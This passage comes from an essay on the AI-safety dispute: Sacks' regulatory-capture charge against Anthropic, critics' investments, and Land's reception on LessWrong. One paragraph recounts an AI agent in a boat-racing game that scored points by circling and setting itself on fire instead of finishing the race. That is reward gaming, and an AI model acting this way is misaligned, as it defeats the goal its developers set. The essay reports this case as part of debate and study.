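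On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means an industry bending the rules, or the officials who enforce them, to its own advantage. Sacks also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups, as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei published a defence of the company the following week, as Market Briefs' *Anthropic CEO Fires Back After Trump Officials Call Company "Fear-Mongers"* (2025) recounts.

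Unlike most of the accusations, this one is about a specific company, so people can check it against the laws that company supported. California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed in September 2025, places its heaviest duties on AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic has to comply, while small start-ups are mostly exempt, so the law would be a poor way to keep them out. It could still hurt a rival that has just crossed the threshold, and one law is not enough to judge a company's whole strategy.

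Clark's history also counts against the idea that he invented his fears for commercial reasons. In December 2016, when he and Amodei worked at OpenAI, they described an AI that was learning to play a boat-racing game. It learned to score more by driving in circles and repeatedly setting itself on fire than by finishing the race. They still worry about the problem they saw in that behavior, which they described more than four years before Anthropic had any products to protect.

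Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, reads Sacks as claiming that talk of AI safety is merely one company's commercial tactic. Even if this were proven, it would affect only some of Clark's claims. Other engineers can train a boat to chase points and see the result for themselves. But Clark relies on Anthropic's own tests when he says that Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows more signs of awareness of its situation, and on his own experience when he says that smarter systems develop more complicated goals. It is reasonable to want confirmation of those two claims from someone Anthropic does not employ.

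Clark speculates about motives too. He says that many people "desperately want to believe" that AI is only a tool, and that some are spending enormous sums to persuade others of it. They may have these motives, but he would still have to show that they are wrong to think AI is only a tool.

### The critics' investments

Andreessen has his own reasons to oppose regulation. According to Mother Jones, his firm has invested in dozens of AI companies. He was also on the board of Meta, one of the biggest companies, when he complained about big companies in 2023. Programmable Mutter's *Silicon Valley and the Second American Century* quotes him on his firm's advocacy for small technology companies, where he says "obviously there's self-interest".

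In August 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI regulation. Sacks is a venture capitalist. In November 2025, the *New York Times* counted at least 449 companies with ties to AI among his investments, though he disputed the article. Verdon's company designs computer hardware for AI. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI regulation.

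Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* applies the suspicion to both camps and says that Silicon Valley's philosophies tend to justify making their followers rich. Effective altruists can tell themselves that they are earning a fortune to give it away, and accelerationists can tell themselves that investing theirs is the best form of charity. The warning is fair, but self-interest explains the views of only some people in this dispute. Land has no AI company to promote, and he expects superintelligence to kill everyone. Pinker is a professor, and so were several of the philosophers who made the most careful objections to the orthogonality thesis.

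Andreessen invests in AI companies. This has no bearing on his argument that a machine cannot want anything, but it matters more when he asks readers to trust him. He says it is "obvious to everyone in the Bay Area" that AI risk has become a cult, but that people elsewhere may not see it. Readers who cannot check this claim have good reason to take his investments into account.

### Land's reception on LessWrong

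Safety researchers and their allies have sometimes been as dismissive as their critics. When lumpenspace, who argues that competition removes arbitrary goals, posted a collection of Land's writing about orthogonality on LessWrong, some readers downvoted it. One called it propaganda and particularly disliked the opening, in which Land considers whether his movement is fascist or racist before discussing minds. This reader admitted that his first impulse had been to downvote the post for ideological reasons without properly reading it, but he then read it and downvoted it because he thought it was bad.

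lumpenspace also provoked some of the hostility himself. His introduction made fun of the site's users. He told one critic that he seemed not to have read the post, and he accused another of using a second account, for which he apologised. He had also reworded Land's posts, so readers who complained of vague prose were partly complaining about his writing.

The reader who complained of propaganda did engage with the argument. He wrote out the dispute as a series of claims and replies, concluded that Land never explains why a machine would give up its goal, and asked what he had missed. Another reader voted for the post because he thought accelerationism needed better criticism. He pointed out that nobody had recommended anything that answered Land's actual point, and said he wouldn't know what to recommend either. Taylor's much more sympathetic reviews of Land appeared on the same site and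 led to long discussions.

One participant in the discussion passed on a theory that many people who want to speed up AI are nihilists. According to the theory, they cannot picture a good future after superintelligence, so they conclude that there isn't one and help along whatever is already happening. He offered no evidence beyond the theory's plausibility. It may be true of some of them, but they could still be right that a superintelligence would lose interest in paperclips.
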